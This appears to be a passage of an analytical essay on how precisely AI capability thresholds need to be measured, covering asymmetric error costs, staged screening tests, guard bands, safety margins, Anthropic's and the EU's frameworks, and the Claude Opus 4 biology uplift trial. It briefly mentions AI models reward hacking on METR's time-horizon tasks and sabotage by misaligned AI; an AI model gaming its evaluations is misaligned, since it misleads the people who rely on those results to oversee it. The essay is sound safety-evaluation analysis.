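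OpenAI's definitions suggest that the consequences of a wrong verdict may grow gradually around its "High" threshold but jump at its "Critical" one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definitions, in which "High" capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" ones present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector." The assessment also found that OpenAI attaches no probabilities to specific risks, so nobody can calculate from the framework how quickly the consequences of a mistake grow with distance from the threshold.

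*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also points out that the same capability can pose a manageable or an intolerable risk, depending on existing defenses and current threats. Anterola and colleagues include the type of release in their model, because anyone can copy openly published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and remove the safety training. A fixed capability threshold can therefore only approximate the point where safeguards become worthwhile.

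Unlike harm, duties change in steps, both in companies' safety frameworks and in law. Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Harming 51 people is barely worse than harming 50, but it falls into a different legal category.

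A sudden change in safeguards doesn't by itself make a mistake expensive. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $10 million of expected harm at the threshold, plus another $1 million for each point of capability above it. Wrongly clearing a model one point over the threshold allows $11 million of expected harm but saves $10 million on safeguards, so the net loss is $1 million, just as in the gradual case.

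Legal penalties and lost trust have no such offset. A company that promised safeguards above 50% and released a model at 51% without them has broken its promise, even if the extra harm is tiny. The effects may also spread to other companies. Anterola and colleagues worry that when outsiders can't verify thresholds, one company's weaker standards pressure its competitors to match them. A series of borderline verdicts that all favor the developer could have a similar effect.

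So some of the consequences of a wrong verdict near an AI threshold are stepwise, and a developer may have good reason to seek more precision there than the harm alone would justify. Stating the indifference zone in the commitment would reduce the stepwise consequences, because an honest verdict inside the zone would then break no promise. But developers might come to treat the far edge of the zone as the real threshold.

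### When false clearance costs more than a false alarm

In the example with ten-million-dollar safeguards, a one-point mistake costs the same in either direction. Imposing safeguards on a model one point below the threshold costs ten million dollars and prevents nine million of harm, again a net loss of one million. Larger mistakes are not symmetrical, because a false alarm can never lose more than the ten million spent on safeguards, while clearing a model 40 points over the threshold loses 40 million. A false clearance can also be harder to undo. A developer can lift unnecessary safeguards after a better test, but can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

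*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the standard rule for unequal costs, in a setting where engineers decide whether to approve a production process. Translated to AI, if a false clearance costs $C_c$ and a false alarm costs $C_a$, the decision maker should clear the model only if

$$\Pr(\text{model has reached the threshold}) \le \frac{C_a}{C_c + C_a}$$

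If a false clearance is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a model should be cleared only if the probability that it is above the threshold is at most 5%. If a false clearance is 100 times as bad, the limit is about 1%. This probability takes into account the test result and all other evidence, so it isn't the same as the test's error rate. Staying within the limit means setting the clearing score below the threshold. At 100 to 1, and with no other information about the model, the score should be about 2.3 standard errors below if all mistakes of the same kind are equally bad, but only 1.7 if mistakes get worse with distance from the threshold.

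Kaur also bases the evidence a developer needs on how many times worse an unsafe release would be than an unnecessary delay. If it would be 100 times worse, a developer who starts with even odds that the model is dangerous needs a test result that cuts those odds a hundredfold. If a dangerous model does harm on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, Kaur's formula requires about 915 prompts with no harmful responses. If an unsafe release would be only 10 times worse, it requires 458. Increasing the ratio tenfold only doubles the length of the test here, so disagreement about the exact ratio needn't delay planning.

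Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to "invert the usual priorities of behavioral science", because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. But they set the risks of the two errors equal. They recommend a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, which leaves a 5% risk of missing it, and they accept the same 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there. If a miss is far more harmful, its permitted risk should be lower than that of a false alarm.

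A decision rule can also guard too heavily against one kind of error. Manski's 2019 paper compares two ways to choose between an existing treatment and a new one after a trial with 145 patients in each group. Picking the treatment that did better in the trial gives a maximum expected loss of one percentage point in the outcome. A conventional hypothesis test gives a maximum of five, because it requires such strong evidence for the new treatment that it often rejects a better one. That requirement makes sense only if wrongly adopting a new treatment is much worse than wrongly rejecting one.

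When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, EPA accounts for this partly by choosing what to presume. If missing contamination is the worse mistake, the team presumes that the site is contaminated until the data show otherwise. The gray region, where the team tolerates mistakes, then lies entirely below the limit, from 80 to 100 parts per million in EPA's example, and the tolerated mistakes are unnecessary cleanups. An AI tester could likewise presume that a model has reached a threshold of 50% and tolerate false alarms between 40% and 50%. This also removes the temptation to treat the far edge of the gray region as the threshold, because none of the mistakes tolerated there are false clearances.

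Somebody still has to choose the cost ratio. Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, call the choice of a decision rule for industrial products a business decision, since the relative costs of accepting bad products and rejecting good ones depend on the product. Leaving the choice to an AI developer is harder to justify, because the developer bears the cost of delay after a false alarm while the public bears much of the harm from a false clearance. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise companies and governments to settle for "good, not perfect" thresholds and to err on the side of safety. They also want a range of stakeholders to help set the thresholds, and the case for outside involvement is just as strong for the cost ratio.

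## A rough test first, a precise test only if needed

Matching a test's precision to the model's distance from the threshold sounds circular, because finding that distance takes a test. If only a precise test could reveal the distance, this advice would be useless, since testers would have to run the precise test to learn whether they needed it.

A rough estimate of the distance is enough to start with, and it takes few tasks to get. Near a 50% success rate, a 50-task test has a standard error of about seven points, which is small enough to distinguish a model at 20% from one at 50%, but too large to distinguish 45% from 50%. A tester can therefore run a short test (a screen) on every model, accept the result when the score is far from the threshold, and run a longer test only on the remaining models.

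### A screen with 50 tasks

Suppose the threshold is 50% and the tester has 50 independent tasks. The tester clears any model that solves 18 or fewer and gives every other model a longer test. A model exactly at the threshold would solve 18 or fewer about 3% of the time, and 19 or fewer about 6% of the time, so 18 is the highest cutoff that keeps the risk of false clearance under 5%. These probabilities depend only on the threshold and the number of tasks, so the tester can set the cutoff without first guessing how far the model is from the threshold.

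A model with a true rate of 20% passes this screen more than 99% of the time, but a model at 40% passes only 34% of the time. Missing the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached the threshold, and usually means that 50 tasks were too few to tell.

If the second test also has a 5% risk of false clearance, a model at the threshold has two chances to be wrongly cleared, and the total risk rises to about 8%. The tester can bring this back to 5% by making the second test stricter, but it then needs about 1,400 trials instead of 1,080 to resolve five points. Alternatively, the tester can lower the screen's cutoff to 15. The screen then adds so little to the total risk that about 1,100 trials are enough in the second test. The table compares the two plans, assuming that the second test uses new tasks.

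| True rate | Cleared by screen, cutoff 18 | Average total trials | Cleared by screen, cutoff 15 | Average total trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1,400 | 0.3% | 1,150 |
| 40% | 34% | 980 | 10% | 1,050 |
| 30% | 86% | 250 | 57% | 520 |
| 20% | over 99% | 53 | 97% | 84 |

A single test that resolves five points takes 1,080 trials for every model. With the lower cutoff, staging takes at most about 6% more trials than that, and over 90% fewer for a model at 20%. Across all the models tested, staging takes no more trials in total than the single test if the screen clears at least one model in 15. The higher cutoff takes fewer trials than the lower one for models at 30% or 40% and more for models at the threshold, so the better choice depends on where a developer expects its models to be.

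A very high score can also be enough to decide. A model at the threshold solves 32 or more of the 50 tasks only about 3% of the time, so a developer who sees such a score could stop testing and add the safeguards. A tester can also check the results after every task. The standard method for this, the sequential probability ratio test, can reduce the number of trials by about 40% on average.

### Anthropic's fourfold check

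Anthropic used a two-stage scheme from 2024 until early 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May, the first stage was a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment.

A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it met either of two conditions. The first was a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning that the model had improved on automated tests in risky domains as much as if Anthropic had trained the older model with four times the computing power. The second was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. If none of this applied,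 the model needed no further testing.

The comprehensive assessment was far more demanding, and Anthropic hoped to finish it within about a month. Staff had to map the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They had to test versions without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much the results would improve before the next round. If they couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it.

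The preliminary check measured how far a model had advanced since the last full assessment, not how far it remained from the threshold. Skipping further tests was therefore safe only if the last assessment had found a model too far below the threshold for a fourfold increase to reach it. The check sensibly compared each model with the last one fully assessed rather than the last one released, so a series of small upgrades would eventually trigger a full assessment.

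It was harder to establish whether the gap was wide enough. The first version of the policy had mentioned a sixfold buffer. In an October 2024 review, included in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and thought the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Version 2.2 made some allowance for distance by letting the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model was barely below a threshold.

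Anthropic also used easier tasks as a screen for AI research, where its policy had two thresholds. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Both are hard to test directly, so Anthropic first tested whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do these tasks was very unlikely to be able to replace a researcher, so failure ruled out both thresholds. If a model passed, Anthropic still had to test for the thresholds themselves.

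A screen like this stops saving work once new models routinely get past it. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that models had reached that point by early 2026. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective assessments than the company would like.

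Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on December 2. The rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer include the fourfold and six-month criteria, but they keep the comparison with earlier models. Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. For models it uses only internally, it must publish within 30 days if certain risks increase significantly. It also publishes a general risk report every three to six months, regardless of what these comparisons show.

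The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number. This lets Anthropic use evidence that effective compute doesn't capture, but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model should have triggered a new analysis. The policy still allows simpler evidence when a danger is remote. For sabotage by misaligned AI, a developer's safety argument may at first be fairly simple and rely mostly on what the model can't do. For automated research, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, though it hasn't set any.

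### Lighter tests in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union also has a staged scheme, in a voluntary code published on July 10, 2025, that helps developers comply with its AI Act. The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's powers to demand information or recall models were due to begin in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

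The safety chapter (by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" throughout a model's life. These can be automated, and they don't have to meet the chapter's quality standards for full evaluations. Developers run them at trigger points that they must choose and justify in advance, such as an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a date. Depending on the results, monitoring and any serious incidents, they then test more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full risk assessment.

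Anthropic's old scheme, version 2.2, required no further testing of a new model that was not notably more capable. The code is stricter on this point because a developer must complete a full assessment before putting any covered model on the market, even if the light tests were reassuring. The developer can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. Between full assessments, the light tests help decide whether anything more is needed.

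Recital (a), the chapter's first, comes close to saying that a test can be rough when the result is far from the threshold. It says that developers will often need state-of-the-art methods, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out with a less advanced process." But a recital only explains the purpose of the rules and guides their interpretation, and the rule on model evaluations still requires methods that are at least state of the art. A developer that relied on the recital would also have to defend the word "conclusively", for which the chapter gives no probability. No finite test is strictly conclusive, so the sensible reading is that the distance from the threshold must exceed everything that could plausibly be wrong with the simpler method, including both sampling error and bias. Since a simpler method usually has more of both, it can rule out a risk only for models further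 from the threshold.

Samwald and colleagues also allow a developer to skip some duties, including six-monthly updates to a model's safety report, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the code. The new model must score no higher than the old one on the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any design change that would materially increase the risk.

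With this shortcut, a developer doesn't need to know how far either model is from a threshold, but the verdict on the old model must be right. If the developer wrongly cleared the old model, the mistake carries over to every model it accepts by comparison. Anthropic's fourfold check had the same weakness.

### When the cheap test shares the full test's flaw

Under-elicitation can make both tests wrong. The model from the opening section solves 30% of the tasks without its code tool but would solve 55% with it, which puts it above the 50% threshold. If the tester forgets the tool in the 50-task screen, the model will score 18 or less about 86% of the time, and the tester will wrongly clear it. If the longer test also lacks the tool, the tester will almost certainly clear the model in the remaining 14% of cases. Even a perfect second test could catch the mistake only in that 14%, because the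 tester never runs it on models already cleared by the screen.

The tester should therefore cut trials from a screen before cutting back on elicitation. A good scaffold costs about the same to build whether the tester uses it for 50 tasks or 1,000, and most models will be tested only in the screen. If good elicitation is too expensive, the tester can lower the cutoff instead. For a screen that might understate capability by 25 points, the cutoff has to fall from 18 successes to seven. A model that scores around 5% will still pass almost every time, but one that scores around 20% will pass only about 19% of the time. The screen then clears fewer models, so more of the budget goes to the second stage.

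Anthropic had this problem in its first year of testing. Its 2024 review found that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Finishing one round of tests three days late had given staff time to improve elicitation, so Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. Better tests were probably worth the wait, but a longer interval also means relying on older results.

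Food laboratories divide work between cheap and expensive tests more formally. To look for antibiotic residues in milk or meat, a laboratory may first check whether a sample stops bacteria from growing. This quick test detects many drugs at once but doesn't identify them. The laboratory sends suspicious samples on to a confirmatory method, usually mass spectrometry, which can identify the substance and measure how much is present. European rules allow a screening method to miss at most 5% of samples with a residue at the level of concern. The rules can be less strict about false alarms because the confirmatory test will catch them, whereas nobody routinely retests a sample that passed.

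The two methods also rely on different principles, so something that interferes with bacterial growth is unlikely to cause the same error in a mass spectrometer. A longer run of the same AI benchmark, however, keeps every flaw in the scaffold, the scoring and the choice of tasks. A study with human participants or a red-team campaign by experts would be a better confirmatory test, as long as the testers also fix any elicitation problem they find.

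Laboratories can also add a known amount of a drug to clean samples and count how many the screen misses. AI testers can do something similar if they have a model known to have the capability, as Kaur recommends for red-team campaigns. If the screen clears that model, the screen is unsafe. Developers could also rerun old screens on newer models that have since crossed the threshold, to see whether the screens would have flagged them.

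### How long a clearance lasts

Unlike the contamination in a milk sample, an AI model's capability can increase after the model is cleared, as users write better scaffolds for it and developers fine-tune it or give it new tools. The developer also trains a successor. The measured distance from the threshold therefore shrinks, so a clearance needs an expiry date.

If capability grows at a roughly steady pace, the tester can estimate that date. For a time horizon that doubles every $D$ months, a clearance lasts about

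$$t = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{\tau}{h}\right)$$

months, where $\tau$ is the threshold and $h$ is the current horizon. METR's verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max makes a useful example, because it also covered models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months. Assume a threshold of 20 hours and a doubling time of four months. Starting from METR's best estimate of two hours and 42 minutes, OpenAI's models would reach the threshold in nearly a year. Starting from the top of the published interval, five hours and 50 minutes, they would take about seven months. With both of METR's corrections, for faulty tasks and reward hacks, the top of the interval was 17 hours and 24 minutes, which leaves less than four weeks.

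A more precise test therefore lets the developer wait longer before retesting, even when today's verdict is clear. A cautious tester should measure the distance to the threshold from the top of the interval, so a rough test clears a model for less time than a precise one with the same score. The developer can choose between a test that takes more effort now and an easier one that it will soon have to repeat.

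Each repeat of the screen adds another chance of false clearance. If a developer tests a model at the threshold with 50 new tasks each month for six months, the model has about an 18% chance of passing at least once with a cutoff of 18, and about a 2% chance with a cutoff of 15. Frequent screens should therefore have stricter cutoffs than occasional ones.

A fixed interval is easy to enforce but fits few models well. In the Codex-Max example, six months is slightly shorter than the clearance based on the published interval and far too long for the clearance with both corrections. Samwald and colleagues combine fixed dates with events that trigger an update. A developer's safety report must state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for safety would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs or if another development materially undermines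 the argument, such as further training, access to new tools or the discovery that an evaluation was materially inaccurate. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

One exception is for a model whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and resources haven't changed since the last report. A developer could be tempted to apply this exception to any model it hasn't retrained, even if outsiders have found much better ways to use it. Version 2.2's six-month criterion was clearer because it applied to existing models as well as new ones and counted better prompting and scaffolding.

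A developer may also decide that it is too close to a threshold to wait for a test to confirm the crossing. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic reported in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on the performance of its existing models. One day earlier, Anthropic had reported that it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Version 3.4 allows for this because it counts an expected doubling in the pace of AI progress as well as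 an observed one.

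## Safety margins and what to do when the result is unresolved

Some models still score close to a threshold after the developer has run every test it can. The developer then needs a rule for what a borderline score permits, preferably one it wrote before seeing the score. Factories and regulators have long needed such rules for machine parts and water samples that measure just inside a limit.

### Guard bands

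Metrologists, who study measurement, have a standard guide to these decisions called JCGM 106. It appears in full in OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a publication of the International Organization of Legal Metrology. The basic quantity is the probability that an item really is within the limit. For an upper limit $T$, a measured value $y$ and a standard uncertainty $u$, this is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-y}{u}\right)$$

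where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its center. In one of the guide's examples, a diode measures 0.07 volts inside its limit with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 volts, so there is a 92% probability that it conforms. The formula assumes that the tester knew little about the item beforehand and has already corrected for every significant bias that anyone has recognized.

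The simplest decision rule, called simple acceptance, passes any item that measures within the limit. An item that measures exactly at the limit has an even chance of actually being beyond it, so people who use this rule usually also cap the measurement uncertainty.

Under guarded acceptance, the tester clears a model only if its score is below the threshold by a set amount. This gap is called a guard band in metrology and a safety margin in AI evaluation. The cutoff used in the inverse-square rule, 1.645 standard errors below the threshold, gives a guard band for a 5% risk. ISO 14253-1, a standard for industrial products, sets a default guard band of two standard uncertainties, which keeps the risk at or below 2.3%.

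For a threshold of 50 and a 5% risk, a tester can clear scores up to about 42 if the standard uncertainty is 5, and up to about 47 if it is 2.

| Score | Standard uncertainty | Chance the model has reached 50 | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 2.3% | cleared | cleared |
| 45 | 5 | 16% | cleared | unresolved |
| 45 | 2 | 0.6% | cleared | cleared |
| 49 | 2 | 31% | cleared | unresolved |

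A score of 45 is unresolved on the rough test but cleared on the precise one, so a promise to clear models "below 45" commits a developer to very little unless it states the uncertainty.

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit, which metrologists call guarded rejection. Police use it for speeding tickets because they want to be sure that a driver broke the law. OIML gives the example of a radar gun with a relative uncertainty of 2% and a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure, the police should ticket only drivers whose measured speed is at least 107 km/h. With an uncertainty of 5%, the same formula would raise that figure to 118 km/h, and more speeders would avoid a ticket.

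The choice of rule determines whether a developer benefits from a noisy test. If a developer must add safeguards only when there is clear evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, noise helps the developer avoid adding them. Under guarded acceptance, noise makes it harder for the developer to get a model cleared, which gives it a reason to test well.

AI developers also face borderline cases more often than a well-run factory does. A factory can aim for the middle of the permitted range, so few of its products come near a limit. AI developers keep making their models more capable, so some model is likely to land near any threshold that capabilities eventually cross.

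### Room for error and room for progress

A margin for measurement error covers the possibility that the model is already more capable than its score suggests. Developers also need a buffer for the progress they expect before the next test. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework therefore has alert thresholds, which flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before its next evaluation. A model can trigger an alert even when it is clearly still below the critical level.

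Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included some headroom of this kind. It was meant to cover the chance that, in the months after testing, someone would fine-tune the model through Anthropic's products, or steal it, and so push it over a threshold. Anthropic said these effects were very difficult to estimate.

Suppose the threshold is 50%, the test has a standard error of three points, and it might understate capability by five points. Scores are also rising by about two points a month, and the next test is six months away. The tester then needs a margin of about five points for sampling error, five for under-elicitation and 12 for progress, so the highest score that allows a clearance is 28%. Running ten times as many trials would raise that cutoff only to about 31%, because it reduces only the sampling error. Testing every two months would help more, raising the cutoff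 to 36%, because progress takes up most of the margin.

The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin that covers more than measurement error. Under Measure 4.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, developers must define measurable levels of risk in terms of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must then apply a safety margin when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to take account of three sources of uncertainty:

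- changes in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- failures of safeguards, which someone might circumvent or switch off

The past accuracy of similar assessments is useful to include because it gives developers a reason to track how accurate their forecasts are. If a developer's earlier forecasts of capability were typically ten points too low, a five-point margin is hard to defend. The third source is different because being further below a capability threshold doesn't make a safeguard more reliable. This source matters for a model that has crossed the threshold and is acceptable only because of its safeguards.

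Measure 4.1 sets no minimum width for the safety margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk." The developer must give details of the margin in the report it sends to the EU's AI Office. This flexibility is reasonable because no single number would suit both a cyberattack benchmark and a trial with human participants. But it also lets a developer choose a narrow margin and leave the AI Office to argue that it should have been wider.

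### Acting as if the model had crossed the threshold

When a score falls inside the margin, the tester can measure again, but that may take too long or cost too much. The developer can instead act as if the model had crossed the threshold, while still reporting that the result is unresolved.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic's models at first needed only Level 2. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold for Level 3, it had to apply the Level 3 safeguards and check that the model didn't need Level 4. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some responses or substituting a weaker model. Failing that, it would have to withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the missing safeguard was security. Anthropic wrote that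 there might be a substantial period when it couldn't rule out the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

Under this default, the developer pays for either precision or safeguards. If a model scores 45% on 100 tasks and the threshold is 50%, the standard error is five points and the result is unresolved. Another 520 tasks would cut the standard error to two points. With no other information about the model, there is about a 65% chance that the combined score would then be low enough to clear the model. This ignores the small extra risk of false clearance from testing twice. If the safeguards cost $10 million, the extra tasks are worth up to $6.5 million to the developer. If the model had scored 49%, the chance of clearance would be 31% and the extra tasks would be worth at most $3.1 million.

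Safeguards become relatively more attractive as the score gets closer to the threshold, and when the developer expects to need them soon anyway. A developer whose next model will almost certainly cross the threshold gains only a few months by showing that the current one is below it. Anthropic was in roughly this position in the spring of 2025.

### The trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 that May. A model met the threshold for Level 3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biology, where it thought the consequences could be largest.

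One of the tests was a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic defined uplift as the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. Based on its threat analysis, it had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It used similar limits for the trial, even though it considered a written plan a much weaker test than real work. The group without a model scored 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13% and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. The uplift was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan contained critical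 failures.

Under simple acceptance, Anthropic would have cleared Opus 4, since 2.53 is below 2.8. Instead it judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3). Whether that was right depends on how uncertain the ratio is, but Anthropic doesn't define the "±" in its account of the trial.

There are three common meanings. The figure could be the standard deviation among participants, half the width of a 95% confidence interval, or the standard error of the average. If $a$ is the average with the model and $b$ the average without it, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is approximately

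$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{SE}_a}{a}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\text{SE}_b}{b}\right)^2}$$

The table gives the results for each meaning, assuming nine people per group where that matters and no other information about the models.

| Meaning of ± | 95% range for Opus 4's uplift | Chance Opus 4 is below 2.8 | Chance Sonnet 4 is below 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 71% | over 99% |
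| Half of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 64% | 95% |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 57% | 80% |

Anthropic was right not to clear Opus 4 on this trial, whichever meaning it had in mind. Even on the most favorable one, there was a 29% chance that the uplift exceeded the acceptable limit. (With groups this small, the true ranges are somewhat wider than the bell curve suggests.)

The verdict on Sonnet 4 depends more on what the ± means. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% ± 0.30% of harmful requests. The 0.30% can't be a standard deviation among responses, which would be about 12 points. If Anthropic used a 95% interval in both places, Sonnet 4 only just meets a 5% risk limit. Participants also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, so 1.70 may be too low. Anthropic did not expect further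 testing to change its verdict.

Most of the uncertainty in the uplift ratio comes from the internet-only group. An error of 13 points is about half of that group's score but only a fifth of the Opus 4 group's, so the internet-only score accounts for 86% of the variance in the logarithm of the ratio. Anthropic would have reduced the uncertainty more by adding people to the internet-only group than to the Opus 4 group. But if the estimated uplift had stayed at 2.53, showing that it was below the threshold would have taken about 80 people per group if the "±" is a standard deviation, and more than 700 if it is a standard error.

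More participants wouldn't have solved the problems with the limits themselves. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that readers can't tell where the limits came from, and that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion for significant risk, a gain of 80 points, would require a score of 105%. If scores stop at 100%, no result against that baseline could have met either criterion, so the trial could find the risk acceptable or leave the question open, but it couldn't show that Opus 4 was dangerous.

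Anthropic also had evidence from Deloitte's experts, who questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but still made critical errors. Two sets of automated virology tasks provided further evidence. On these, a score below 50% counted as ruling out the Level 3 capability, a score above 80% counted as evidence for it, and a score in between meant more evaluation was needed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one set and 72% on the other, counting the best of five attempts.

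Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle zone. Anthropic noted that these scores were below the 80% mark, but the mark for clearing a model was 50%. Anthropic's case for clearing Sonnet 4 therefore had to rest on the planning trial, the experts' opinion and the comparison with an older model.

Anthropic also had to check Opus 4 against the Level 4 threshold, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programs. It was confident that the model was far below this threshold, although it described its work on the threshold as preliminary. Anthropic therefore needed much better evidence for the nearer threshold than for this one.

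### Safeguards first, evidence later

Anthropic released Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action" and kept Sonnet 4 at Level 2. It could apply the Level 3 safeguards quickly because it had begun preparing them early, even though its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Anthropic's main safeguard against misuse of Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. To prevent theft, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards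 if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The safeguards imposed a moderate burden. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected the security standard to require 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. It later called the overall burden reasonable.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, in July 2025. It treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" threshold in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August.

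Precaution works only where the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers didn't cover traffic on its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A better capability test would not have revealed this gap, because the failure was in the safeguards rather than the test result.

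Meanwhile, Anthropic looked for better evidence. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small trial from 2024 in which eight people did basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, so the result didn't show much about uplift. Anthropic then helped sponsor a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum.

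That study was probably *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks relevant to virology without human guidance.

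Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four of 77 with AI models (5.2%) and five of 76 without (6.6%). The rate with AI models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The study would have needed about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the rate without AI models.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

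The top of that range is just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, so the pooled result, taken at face value, would put the AI models of mid-2025 under the limit, including any version of Claude in the study. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and a determined attacker might spend much longer than eight weeks. Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory studies could understate uplift because they are short, or overstate it by giving participants equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get. The study is better evidence than the planning trial, but it doesn't settle whether the models are under the limit.

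It also came late, as Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and an upper bound for mid-2025 models was of little help with a more capable one.

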